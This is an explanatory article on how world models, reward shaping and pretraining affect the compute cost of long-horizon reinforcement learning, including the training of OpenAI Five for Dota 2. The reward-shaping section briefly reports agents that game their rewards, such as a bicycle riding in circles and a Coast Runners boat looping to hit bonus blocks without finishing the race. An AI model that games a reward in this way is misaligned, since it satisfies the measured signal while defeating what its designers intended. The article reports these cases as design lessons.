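# How much world models, reward shaping and pretraining cut the compute cost of long-horizon reinforcement learning

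## What compute is spent on in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. It produced programs that mastered Go and many video games, and developers now use it to improve language models at mathematics, coding and work with computers. It requires a great deal of experience, especially when a task is long and rewards are rare. Three methods are said to reduce the resources it needs: a learned model of the environment in which the program can practise, extra rewards for progress along the way, and a network already trained on recorded human data. Whether any of them saves resources overall depends on which resources one counts.

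### Policies, rewards and values

The learner, or agent, acts in an environment such as a maze, a game or a web browser. An environment step is one action and the observation and reward that follow it. The reward is a single number, and on most steps of most long tasks it is zero. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions, now usually a neural network. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the horizon is the number of steps in an episode, or between an action and the reward that depends on it. A reward is sparse if it is rarely nonzero, often only at the end of a successful episode.

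What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards still to come. Most methods shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps ahead and 0.00004 if it is 1,000 steps ahead. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from a given state under a given policy. An agent with a good value function can judge a move in the middle of an episode without waiting for the end, but it must receive some reward before it can learn such a function.

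A model-free method learns its policy or value function directly from experience. A model-based method also learns a world model, which Zidan, Pan and colleagues define in *World Models* (2026) as a system that predicts the next state, observation and reward from the current state and action. The agent can then plan with the model or train on imagined rollouts, which are sequences of steps generated by the model instead of the environment. This can reduce the number of real steps, meaning steps taken in the task's own environment or simulator rather than in a learned copy. However, the agent may exploit the model's mistakes and learn behaviour that works only in imagination. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff that "trades real-environment cost for model-bias risk".

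Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one of two model-free algorithms that come up often. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO collects a batch of steps with the current policy, then makes several passes of updates over that batch. Its clipped objective removes the incentive to move far from the policy that collected the data. PPO usually also learns a value function as a baseline for judging whether an action turned out better than expected.

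*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples a group of answers to the same question from a language model and uses their average reward as the baseline. GRPO therefore needs no value network, which in PPO is typically about as large as the policy.

### Steps, operations, accelerator-hours and elapsed time

Environment steps measure how much experience the agent gathers, and a method that performs well after few steps has high sample efficiency. Arithmetic operations measure the additions and multiplications performed. Accelerator-hours measure how long a run occupies graphics processors or similar chips, including time when the chips are idle. Elapsed time is the wall-clock time from the start of a run to its finish.

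A hypothetical but ordinary run shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a network with 10 million parameters learns from 100 million environment steps. Each step takes about two operations per parameter to choose an action and about six for one pass of training, so the network performs 8 × 10¹⁵ operations in total. A chip that sustains 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish them in 80 seconds. But if the simulator delivers 10,000 steps a second, the run lasts nearly three hours, and the chip is idle for almost all of it. Running ten copies of the simulator in parallel would cut both the elapsed time and the accelerator-hours tenfold without changing the number of steps or operations. A network a hundred times larger would need a hundred times as many operations for the same number of steps.

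Even when methods are compared by step count, their ranking can depend on when reward is measured. Schulman and colleagues compared PPO with ACER and another older algorithm on 49 Atari games. PPO won 30 games on average reward over all of training, but ACER won 28 on average reward over the last 100 episodes.

Parallel machines shorten elapsed time only up to a point. Yang (2026), in *World Models as an Intermediary between Agents and the Real World*, gives the example of machine-learning engineering, where a single action, such as training a model, can take days. Many copies of the agent can wait for results at once, but the learner keeps updating in the meantime, so when a reward arrives, it belongs to a policy the agent no longer follows. The usual correction reweights old data by the ratio of the new policy's probabilities to the old one's, but Yang points out that this ratio can grow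 or vanish exponentially with the number of updates in between.

### A cost identity

Hilton, Tang and Schulman (2023), in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning*, combine the compute used by the environment and the network in one expression. If the network has *N* parameters, the agent takes *E* steps, and each environment step takes as much compute as running a network of *N*ₑ parameters, total compute is proportional to (*N* + *N*ₑ)*E*. They argue that ranking methods by sample efficiency, as the field usually does, in effect counts only the environment's compute. They also derive the rule of thumb that, when training from scratch, it is usually inefficient to use a network that takes much less compute to run than its environment.

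The three remedies call for a few more terms:

$$C = E\,(c_{sim} + c_{act}) + M\,c_{model} + C_{update} + C_{wm} + \varphi\, C_{pre}$$

*E* is the number of real steps. Each step takes *c*_sim compute to simulate and *c*_act compute for the policy to choose an action. The ratio between the two varies enormously by task. For a robot, or for an agent that trains other models, *c*_sim is far larger than every other term. For a language model that answers mathematics questions, *c*_sim is close to zero because the environment only checks the answer, but *c*_act is large because every token the model writes requires a pass through billions of parameters.

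*M* is the number of imagined steps, and *c*_model is the compute used for each, including choosing an action inside the imagined rollout. *C*_update is the compute used to update the policy and value function. Algorithms can reduce the first term by increasing this one, or the reverse. PPO goes over each batch several times, so it performs more updates but needs fewer steps. GRPO has no value network to update, but *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that it often uses far more samples per prompt. The DeepSeekMath run, for example, drew 64 answers for each question.

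*C*_wm is the compute used to train the world model. *C*_pre is the compute used for pretraining, and φ is the share of it that one chooses to count toward the run. If a laboratory pretrains one network and starts ten projects from it, it is reasonable to count a tenth toward each. A team that downloads somebody else's network and counts only its own training has set φ to zero. There is no single correct value of φ, and for a large language model the choice can affect the total more than all the other terms.

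### When a world model pays for itself

Suppose a model-free agent reaches some level of performance in *E*₀ real steps, and a model-based agent reaches the same level in *E*₁. Write *c* for *c*_sim + *c*_act, the full price of a real step, and leave pretraining aside. The world model pays if the real steps it saves are worth more than everything it adds:

$$(E_0 - E_1)\,c \;>\; M\,c_{model} + C_{wm} + \Delta C_{update}$$

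Here Δ*C*_update is the extra cost of updates on imagined data. Now divide by the number of real steps saved, and let *k* be the number of imagined steps the agent takes for each of them:

$$c \;>\; k\,c_{model} + \frac{C_{wm} + \Delta C_{update}}{E_0 - E_1}$$

Suppose a real step takes 1 unit of compute, an imagined step takes 0.1, and the agent takes five imagined steps for every real step it saves. Each saved step then reduces compute by 0.5 units. If the world model and the extra updates use a million units, the method breaks even once it has saved two million real steps. In a fast simulator where a real step also takes 0.1 units, each saved step instead adds 0.4 units, so the method never breaks even, although it looks just as sample-efficient as before.

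The case for world models is therefore strongest where real steps are slow or expensive, as in Yang's examples of robotics, machine-learning engineering and laboratory science. Yang adds that one world model could serve many tasks, which would spread *C*_wm across them, but this is an argument in a position paper, which does not measure the break-even point. Measurements are hard to find. The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the number of real trials from the number of calls to the model (*E* and *M* in the notation above) and notes that researchers seldom report the second.

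Learning to predict can also help an agent that never takes an imagined step. In *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues (2026) tested MR.Q, a model-free agent that learns to predict the next state, the reward and the end of the episode. It uses these predictions only to improve its internal representation, so learning them takes compute but *M* is zero. Over 10 million environment steps in ten groups of control tasks and games, MR.Q matched or beat Newt, a recent agent built around a world model, and needed less elapsed time.

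A plain model-free baseline with no predictive learning also matched or beat Newt in the four groups where the researchers tried it, which slightly weakens the case that prediction explains the result. The short budget probably accounts for some of Newt's deficit, since earlier work on these tasks typically ran for 100 million steps, though MR.Q kept its lead in longer runs of up to 50 million. The comparison between MR.Q and the plain baseline is better evidence for prediction, because MR.Q won in three of those four groups and drew level in the other.

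### A lock with twenty choices

This arithmetic applies only once the agent has found a reward to learn from. Suppose an agent must open a lock with 20 dials, each with two settings. In each episode, it chooses one setting per dial. The reward is 1 if all the choices are right and 0 otherwise, and the agent gets no hints along the way.

Random play opens the lock with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average, which takes about 21 million environment steps. Until the lock first opens, the agent has nothing to learn from. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) describes a similar lock, in which value estimates that start at zero stay at zero until the first complete success. GRPO would do no better, because when every answer in a group earns zero, none is better than the average.

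An agent that never tries the same code twice halves the expected number of episodes, and no strategy can do much better. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (2020) proves that for silent locks like this one, with *A* actions and a horizon of *H*, any algorithm needs a number of samples that grows at least in proportion to *A* to the power *H* − 1. The agent needs these samples to find the reward. Where no search is necessary, Hilton and colleagues measured nearly linear growth with the horizon.

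If the lock instead gave a small reward for each correct choice and ended the episode at the first error, every failed episode would reveal the right setting of one dial. An agent with a perfect memory would make at most 20 errors, so it would open the lock by the 21st episode, within 230 steps. A neural network would take longer because it changes only slightly with each update, but the number of steps needed would no longer grow exponentially with the number of dials.

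Pretraining makes a policy more likely to choose correctly at each dial without changing the lock. If the policy is right 90% of the time at each of the 20 dials, it succeeds in about 12% of episodes (0.9²⁰).

| Situation | Episodes to the first success | Environment steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random play, reward only at the end | 1,048,576 on average | about 21 million |
| No code tried twice, reward only at the end | about 524,000 on average | about 10.5 million |
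| Reward for each correct choice, error ends the episode | 21 at most | 230 at most |
| Pretrained policy, 90% right at each dial | about 8 on average | about 165 |

The last row depends heavily on the assumed accuracy of 90% per dial. At 80% the policy succeeds about once in 87 episodes, and at 99% about four times in five. Errors must also be independent from one episode to the next. A policy that gets the same two of the 20 dials wrong in every episode, and the other 18 right, is also 90% accurate but never opens the lock.

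A world model does not help an agent open the silent lock. It can learn that every code tried so far has earned zero, but this gives no reason to prefer one untried code to another. A world model does help if the dynamics reveal progress. Suppose errors end the episode but correct choices earn nothing. A model that learns which choices end an episode then contains all the information needed to open the lock, and an agent that plans to survive as long as possible opens it in the same 21 episodes.

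Henaff (2019) ran roughly this experiment in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, using a lock with four actions per level and a dead state that the agent could observe. The agent trained several world models at once and sought out situations where their predictions disagreed. It reached the optimal reward on most random seeds at every horizon, while PPO never collected a reward at the longer ones. DQN, a model-free method that learns values, also did well, so the task did not strictly require a world model, but DQN often needed more samples. In a second version, small misleading rewards drew the agent towards the dead state, and only the model-based agent found the best outcome at longer horizons.

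The same work shows that the term *M c*_model can be prohibitively large. On two classic control tasks, Henaff found that rewards were so sparse that planning towards them was computationally impractical even with a perfect model. The agent instead used its models to explore, then trained a value function on the resulting experience. On one of the tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill, this took under 300 episodes, against about 1,200 for DQN. This fourfold saving counts only episodes, not the compute used to train an ensemble of models and plan with them.

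In the cost identity, reward shaping affects *E* and, through it, the number of updates. It doesn't change the compute per step unless the extra reward itself takes a lot of compute, as when a second network has to grade every move. That compute belongs in *c*_sim. A world model adds *M c*_model and *C*_wm to the total and, when it works, also lowers *E*.

Pretraining also lowers *E*, by making early success more likely and by teaching the agent things it would otherwise have to learn from reward. Hilton and colleagues give a rough idea of how much learning this might save. In the video game StarPilot, a person reaches a score of about 20 after a few episodes, while they extrapolate that an infinitely wide network trained from scratch would need 18 million steps, around 10,000 times as many as the person. They add that the comparison is unfair, because the person can already recognise what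 is on the screen. The compute used for pretraining appears in φ*C*_pre. Pretraining usually raises *c*_act and *C*_update as well, since a pretrained language model is far larger than the networks that learn a video game from scratch and every step has to run through it.

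## Reward shaping in small tasks

The lock with a reward for each correct dial is an easy case of reward shaping, because the agent can collect all the extra rewards only by opening the lock. In many other tasks, an agent can keep collecting extra rewards without ever finishing.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres radius around the starting point, because it earned reward on the half of each circle that approached the goal and received no penalty on the other half.

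Other designers have run into the same problem. DeepMind (2020) describes an agent in the boat-racing game Coast Runners that received extra reward for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent went round in circles hitting the blocks instead of finishing the race. Lecture notes from Brown University (2024) give the example of a robot footballer that is rewarded for getting the ball, so it vibrates against the ball and never tries to score.

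### Potential-based shaping

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a form of shaping that rules this out. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a lecture on their paper of the same name, sets out the method. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, which should be higher the closer the state is to success. Each step from *s* to *s*′ then earns the task's own reward plus

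$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the discount factor. Progress earns a bonus, and going back costs about as much as the bonus was worth.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted shaping rewards over an episode of *T* steps:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

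Every potential between the first and the last appears twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) is left, which no action can change. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. In an episode that never ends, the term γᵀΦ(*s*_T) shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Klassen gives a different proof and adds that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal.

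The condition on the final state matters when episodes can stop in states with different potentials, as when a time limit cuts them off. An agent that keeps the last state's potential can then gain by stopping in a high-potential state, even if doing so earns no extra task reward.

A three-by-three grid is enough to check the theorem. The agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 1 for entering the opposite corner, four moves away. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, so it is −4 at the start and 0 at the goal. The first move towards the goal earns 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3 in shaping reward. Moving back earns 0.9 × (−4) + 3 = −0.6. The table gives the total discounted return for three ways of behaving.

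| Behaviour | No shaping | Potential-based shaping | Same bonuses, no penalty for moving away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal in 4 moves | 0.729 | 4.729 | 4.729 |
| Goal in 6 moves, with one move back and a repeat | 0.590 | 4.590 | 5.130 |
| Back and forth forever between the first two squares | 0 | 4.000 | 6.842 |

Potential-based shaping adds 4 to every row, so their order stays the same. Without the penalty, the order reverses and the agent that never arrives scores highest, as in the bicycle example.

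### Where the saving comes from

The theorem concerns which policy is best, and an agent could still take just as long to find that policy with shaping as without it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, treats learning speed as a separate question and finds only partial answers to it. Laud and DeJong gave one in 2003. They described shaping as reducing the "reward horizon", the number of decisions between an action and an informative reward, and showed that when this number is small, learning time depends on the size of a critical region of the task instead of the whole task.

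The grid task in the 1999 paper shows how short shaping can make the reward horizon. Each move earns a reward of −1, with no discounting, and goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, or roughly minus the number of moves still needed. From most squares, trying to move towards the goal raises the potential by 1 on average, which cancels the −1 for the move. Trying to move away lowers the potential by 1 on average, for a total of −2. The agent can therefore tell a good move from a bad one by averaging single-step rewards, however far away the goal is.

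*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) gives a simpler way to get the same effect. Q-learning, a standard model-free method, keeps a table of Q-values, where *Q*(*s*,*a*) estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, the agent moves *Q*(*s*,*a*) a fraction of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

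Imagine two agents that go through the same experience. One receives shaping rewards. The other receives none, but every entry in its table starts higher by Φ(*s*). The first agent's error is

$$r + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

and the second agent's is

$$r + \gamma\max_{a'}\left[Q(s',a') + \Phi(s')\right] - \left[Q(s,a) + \Phi(s)\right]$$

These are the same expression, so each step changes both tables equally, and they always differ by exactly Φ(*s*). That difference is the same for every action in a state, so it doesn't affect an agent that chooses by comparing the actions' values. The usual rules for choosing actions all work this way, including those that sometimes pick at random.

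The designer could therefore have written everything in the extra rewards into the table before the first step. These rewards reduce the experience the agent needs because it starts with a good guess about which states are valuable, and does not have to learn this by passing value back from the goal one state at a time. With a perfect guess, it would need to try each wrong action about once, much as in the lock that ended the episode at the first error.

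*Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) objects that the two methods match only if both agents see the same samples, which it considers an unrealistically strict condition. This seems too harsh for Q-learning with a table, because agents that choose actions the same way also gather the same kind of experience. The objection is stronger for neural networks, a case Wiewiora left open, because nobody can set the starting value of each state separately.

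A guess that is too low can also slow learning. Wiewiora warns that if the starting values are too low, an agent may need exponential time to reach the goal even once. In deterministic tasks, values that are too high keep the time polynomial. The potential in the three-by-three grid is too low, running from −4 to −1 while the true values lie between 0.729 and 1. Suppose the agent's table starts at zero and its first move is into a wall. It stays where it is and earns 0.9 × (−4) + 4 = 0.4. Bumping into the wall now has a higher value in the table than any untried move, so the agent keeps doing it until a random move takes it elsewhere.

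*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) shows that adding a constant to the potential can improve sample efficiency in such cases. If the designer adds 5 to every potential except the goal's, the agent loses 0.1 for bumping into the wall at the start and gains 0.8 for a move towards the goal. But the last move now loses a potential of 4 and gains a reward of only 1, so the agent will try every alternative next to the goal before it settles on the right move. The potential should therefore be only slightly above the true value.

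### Ruling out parts of a maze

In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Pacchiano and colleagues (2022) work out how much a guess of known quality can save. They start from UCBVI, an algorithm that counts how often it has tried each action in each state, uses the counts to estimate where actions lead, and plans with those estimates. To explore systematically, it adds a bonus for actions it has seldom tried. Without other knowledge, the bonus must allow for a reward of 1 on every remaining step, so it is proportional to the horizon *H*. It is also inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tries.

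UCBVI-Shaped is a version of UCBVI that also receives an approximate value function Ṽ. The optimal value of a state can exceed Ṽ by at most a factor of β. The algorithm scales the bonuses to βṼ instead of *H*, so they fade sooner. It also clips its value estimate for each state at βṼ, which lets it ignore parts of the task.

Suppose the best return from a junction is 0.8, and the cap on the room behind the left-hand door is 0.5. Once the agent has tried that door often enough to learn where it leads, its estimate for going left falls below 0.8. With high probability, its estimate for the best action stays at or above 0.8, because the bonuses keep estimates from falling below the true values. The agent therefore stops going left, and stops visiting any room it can reach only through that door. This takes at most on the order of (βṼ_max/Δ)² tries, where Ṽ_max is the largest value of Ṽ and Δ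 is the gap between the best return and the cap, here 0.3.

The result is a bound on regret, the total return the agent loses over *T* episodes by not acting optimally from the start. Leaving out logarithms, its main term is

$$H\,\beta\tilde V_{max}\sqrt{|S_{remain}|\,|A|\,T}$$

where |*S*_remain| is the number of states that Ṽ cannot rule out and |*A*| is the number of actions. The standard bound has *H*² in front and counts every state. A second term, for the cost of ruling states out, grows only with the logarithm of *T*.

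The number of episodes needed to bring the average loss per episode below a fixed level grows with the square of the factor multiplying √*T*. Ruling out half the states therefore halves the main term in the number of episodes, and if βṼ_max is a tenth of *H*, that term falls by a further factor of 100. These are ratios between upper bounds, so the real saving may be much smaller. Knowing only the highest possible return, without a value for each state, would also give much of the factor of 100.

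Gupta and colleagues tested the algorithm in three small mazes: an open grid, a single corridor, and a double corridor in which the agent starts in the middle and one half leads nowhere useful. They compared the full algorithm with versions that only clipped values, only scaled bonuses, or did neither (plain UCBVI). The full algorithm had the lowest regret in every maze, usually followed by clipping alone, then scaling alone, then plain UCBVI. The gain was much larger in the double corridor than in the single one, where the algorithm has little to rule out.

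Moderate errors in Ṽ made little difference. Very large ones slowed learning in the corridors, where only a few paths lead to the goal, but did less harm in the open grid. Plain UCBVI already explores systematically, so the gains would probably be much larger in a comparison with random exploration. Clipping takes only one comparison per state, so fewer episodes should also mean less compute. However, the researchers made Ṽ by computing the true optimal values and distorting them at random, and the regret curves do not include the compute this took.

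### Learning the extra reward

In *Exploration-Guided Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning under Sparse Rewards*, Devidze, Kamalaruban and Singla (2022) try to shape rewards without prior knowledge. Their method, EXPLORS, adds an exploration bonus and a learned reward to the task's reward. The bonus for a state shrinks as the agent revisits it. The learned reward rises for actions that led to more task reward than the agent usually gets from that state, so the agent can be rewarded immediately for an action whose task reward comes much later. The learned reward does not have the potential-based form, so the 1999 theorem does not guarantee that it leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

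They analysed a simplified learner on a chain of states, with *n*₁ states to the right of the start, *n*₂ to the left, and a reward only at the right-hand end. The last column of the table uses the lengths from their experiments, 20 and 40.

| Extra reward | Steps to learn the best policy | With 20 states right, 40 left |
|---|---|---|
| None | at least 2^(*n*₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
| Learned reward only | at least 2^(*n*₁−1) on average | at least 524,288 |
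| Exploration bonus only | *n*₁(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 2) | 1,240 |
| Both | at most *n*₁ + *n*₂ + 2 | at most 62 |

The learned reward is useless by itself because the agent cannot learn it until it first reaches the end of the chain. The bonus gets the agent there, and the learned reward then saves a further factor of 20, apparently because the agent no longer needs a separate pass along the chain for each state.

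With ordinary learning algorithms, EXPLORS outperformed the alternatives on chains, in a grid of four rooms, and in a task where the agent had to pick the one correct key out of ten before going to a goal. In one version of the key task, the goal also gave a reward of 0.01 to an agent with the wrong key. Three methods that learned a reward without an exploration bonus did worse there than no shaping, because the small reward led them to a poor policy. The comparisons count episodes. In the key task, the learned reward also needed a neural network built like the policy's and a critic to estimate values, so EXPLORS reduced compute by less than it reduced episodes.

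### Recent comparisons with and without shaping

Three comparisons from 2026 tested shaping by removing or replacing it. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), an agent had to complete three subtasks in order. With shaping, it converged in 75 episodes. Without shaping, its success rate averaged 5.67% over the same number of episodes, though it reached a similar peak after many more.

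In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a language model wrote the shaping rewards and then revised them. On grid tasks with sparse rewards, the revised versions raised the success rate by 24 to 95 percentage points compared with no shaping. On two of these tasks, a control agent trained for longer without shaping, and its success rate was still 93 and 74 points lower. In two comparisons, the revised rewards outperformed the first drafts by 39 and 55 points. In simulated locomotion, shaping made no significant difference.

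Both works compare success rates at a given budget, so their results do not show by what factor reward shaping reduces the training needed. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time after 75 episodes might need 150 episodes, or 10,000, to match a more successful one.

*RECREG* (2026) is a counterexample. Its agents learn to obey safety rules in a small grid world. Its automated shaping, which computes a potential for each stage of a rule, slightly destabilised learning, and the agent settled on a suboptimal policy. A potential based on cycles made learning more stable and led to the optimal policy. The theorem applied to the automated version too, but it guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, so the agent may still fail to find that policy.

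### What a good potential costs

In the 1999 grid, the designers knew where the goal was and how often moves succeeded. In a harder version, the agent had to collect four flags in order before going to the goal. The potential used the number of subgoals already reached and an estimate of the trip's length, both of which someone had to supply. For the silent 20-dial lock, a helpful potential would have to contain at least part of the code. Gupta and colleagues note that practitioners rarely use the potential-based form, and that large projects such as the one for the video game Dota 2 relied on heavily handcrafted rewards.

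The ideal potential is the optimal value function, as Klassen points out, but computing it amounts to solving the task. On a ten-by-ten grid with known rules, a planner that passes value back one square per sweep needs 18 sweeps to reach the corner opposite the goal, and after that the agent has nothing left to learn. Shaping therefore saves compute only if an approximation takes much less compute to find than the exact solution, for instance because it ignores obstacles or because many related tasks can share it.

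An agent can also learn the potential during training, but then shaping takes time to become useful. *SLOPE* (2026) does this on a ten-by-ten grid. After 10 training iterations, the shaped reward was high only around the goal, and across most of the grid it gave little more guidance than the original sparse reward. The signal did not cover the whole grid until iteration 100.

Having a language model write the rewards replaces the designer's work with compute. The total includes queries to the model, the training runs that test each draft, and some share of the model's pretraining (the term φ*C*_pre in the cost identity).

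## Dota 2 and StarCraft II

Researchers can train an agent in a small maze many times, with and without extra rewards, but such comparisons are rare in long video games because a single training run could take months and thousands of processors. Two projects from 2018 and 2019 show how much compute model-free learning used at that scale. OpenAI trained its Dota 2 agent, OpenAI Five, from random weights with a heavily shaped reward. DeepMind first trained its StarCraft II agent, AlphaStar, to imitate human players, and then to win.

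### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five players, each of whom controls a character called a hero. Each side also regularly receives weaker units, called creeps, that march towards the enemy base on their own. A team wins by destroying the ancient, a building in the enemy's base, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that acts on every fourth frame, or about 20,000 times per game. At each step it chooses among 8,000 to 80,000 actions on average, depending on the hero.

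OpenAI Five uses five copies of one 159-million-parameter network, each controlling one hero. The network learned with PPO, without human replays, by playing against itself in 80% of games and against its older versions in the rest. Batches ranged from about 1 million to 3 million steps, and each step included a decision for every hero.

Berner and colleagues express the discount factor γ as a horizon in game time, equal to the length of a step (0.133 seconds) divided by 1 − γ. During training they raised it from 60 seconds to 840 seconds (about 450 to 6,300 steps). Even the longest horizon is less than a third of a game. With a horizon of 180 seconds, a win 45 minutes away counts for 0.0000003 of its full value, and with 840 seconds it counts for 0.04. At the shorter horizons, the agent could therefore learn the opening only from rewards that arrived well before the game ended.

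Longer horizons helped an agent that was already good. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a 180-second horizon and continued training it with longer ones. It won more often against its earlier self, up to the longest horizons they tried, 6 to 12 minutes.

In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat the world champions, Team OG, 2-0. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the 3,140 games that people abandoned.

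### The compute for Dota 2

Training had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days by the match against OG, or about 6.7 × 10²² operations. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day. OpenAI estimated that the agent had about 45,000 years of play experience, which is roughly 10¹³ steps at 7.5 steps per second.

The compute figure covers only the updates to the network (*C*_update in the cost identity), which accounted for about 30% of the money spent. Choosing actions took another 30%, running the game took 30%, and overheads took the rest.

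OpenAI Five's compute total also includes the compute used to develop the system during training. Berner and colleagues changed the game version, the observations or the network more than twenty times during the run. Each time, they used a method they called "surgery" to convert the old network into one that fitted the new set-up and played about equally well. Afterwards they trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch with the final code. Rerun took two months and 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days, about a fifth of the original total, and beat the final OpenAI Five in over 98% of games. Rerun's total is the better estimate of the compute needed once the design is known, but it leaves out the work of developing that design.

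Rerun used much of its compute to shorten training time. In small tests early in training, a batch as large as Rerun's reached a given skill level about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline but needed eight times as many machines, so it used about 3.2 times as much compute. Berner and colleagues suspect that large batches help more later in training.

OpenAI Five could not save experience by reusing each sample several times, as PPO usually does. Using each sample two or three times could halve the speed of learning, so training would need about twice as many updates and save few or no game steps. In the run that used each sample about six times, the agent never became competent. Training on data that was about eight network versions old, or a few minutes in a run of months, also slowed learning significantly.

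### The shaped reward

Berner and colleagues wrote the reward function once, at the start of the project, from their own knowledge of the game. They gave some rewards to every hero on the team and others only to the hero responsible.

| Event | Reward | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Team |
| Change in the ancient's health | 5 for all of it | Team |
| Destroying a defensive tower | 2.25 to 4.5, depending on its position | Team |
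| Destroying a barracks | 6 | Team |
| Destroying a shrine, which heals heroes | 2.25 | Team |
| Unlocking mega creeps, which are much stronger than ordinary ones | 4 | Team |
| Gaining the Aegis, an item that revives its holder | 5 | Team |
| Losing the courier, which carries items | −2 | Team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | Hero |
| Spending gold on items without using the courier | 0.0006 per unit | Hero |
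| Gaining experience points, which make a hero stronger | 0.002 per point | Hero |
| Change in health | 2 for all of it | Hero |
| Change in mana, which powers spells | 0.75 for all of it | Hero |
| Dying | −1 | Hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | Hero |
| Landing the killing blow on a creep | −0.16 | Hero |
| Killing a friendly creep to deny it to the enemy | 0.15 | Hero |
| Leaving an assigned part of the map | −0.15 per second | Hero |

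A kill carries a penalty, but it also brings gold and experience, which already earn a large reward, so the penalty only reduces the total. Two-thirds of the reward for destroying a building arrives gradually as the building loses health, so the agent gets some credit for an attack that fails to destroy it. Each point of a hero's health is worth five times as much near death as at full health.

Three adjustments apply to these numbers. First, each hero's reward falls by the average reward of the enemy team, so the two sides cannot both profit from the same behaviour. Second, every reward except the one for winning shrinks by 40% for each ten minutes of play. Heroes grow so powerful that the late game would otherwise produce most of the reward, and the agent would neglect the opening. A barracks that falls after 30 minutes earns about 1.3 instead of 6. Third, teammates share their rewards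 according to a number τ between 0 and 1, called team spirit:

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\,\rho_i + \tau\,\bar\rho$$

Here ρᵢ is the reward hero *i* earned and ρ̄ is the team's average. Low values of τ give each hero a clearer signal about its own actions and worked best early in training. Berner and colleagues raised τ from 0.3 to 1 over the run because the heroes win or lose as a team.

With these weights, a hero that collects 1,000 gold in the opening minutes earns nearly 6, more than the reward for winning. Berner and colleagues modelled the function loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that its guarantee does not apply. The health term behaves roughly like a potential, since damage cancels the reward for healing, but the gold term does not, because a hero keeps the reward after spending or losing the gold.

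A team member found by accident that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero let it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version, while the shaped reward stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues think this is why training had not found the improvement. They had also added a penalty for leaving an assigned part of the map, to stop all five heroes from crowding together, but a later test with and without the penalty showed little benefit.

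### Rewarding only the win

OpenAI (2018) tested reward shaping in a simpler version of Dota 2 with one hero on each side. An agent whose reward depended only on winning or losing learned about ten times more slowly than one with a shaped reward, and its progress partly levelled off midway through training. It reached semi-professional level, with a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, which rates players from the results of their games. OpenAI's best one-on-one agent, which had a shaped reward, reached 90.

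Reading the extra rewards from the game takes almost no compute, so a tenfold reduction in training should reduce compute by close to tenfold. The gap between 70 and 90 is harder to interpret because the best agent may have trained for longer or on more hardware than the test, which used 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors. If so, part of its lead is not due to the reward.

Berner and colleagues repeated the test at small scale with five heroes on each side. They lengthened the horizon from 180 seconds to an hour. With the longer horizon, a win 45 minutes away keeps about 47% of its value. The agent reached a rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0, a hand-written program scores about 105, and the version that beat OG scores 254. It needed far more experience than the agent with shaping and played worse at the beginning of the game, but it learned to coordinate fights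 near the end. Because the test changed both the reward and the horizon, it does not measure the effect of the reward alone.

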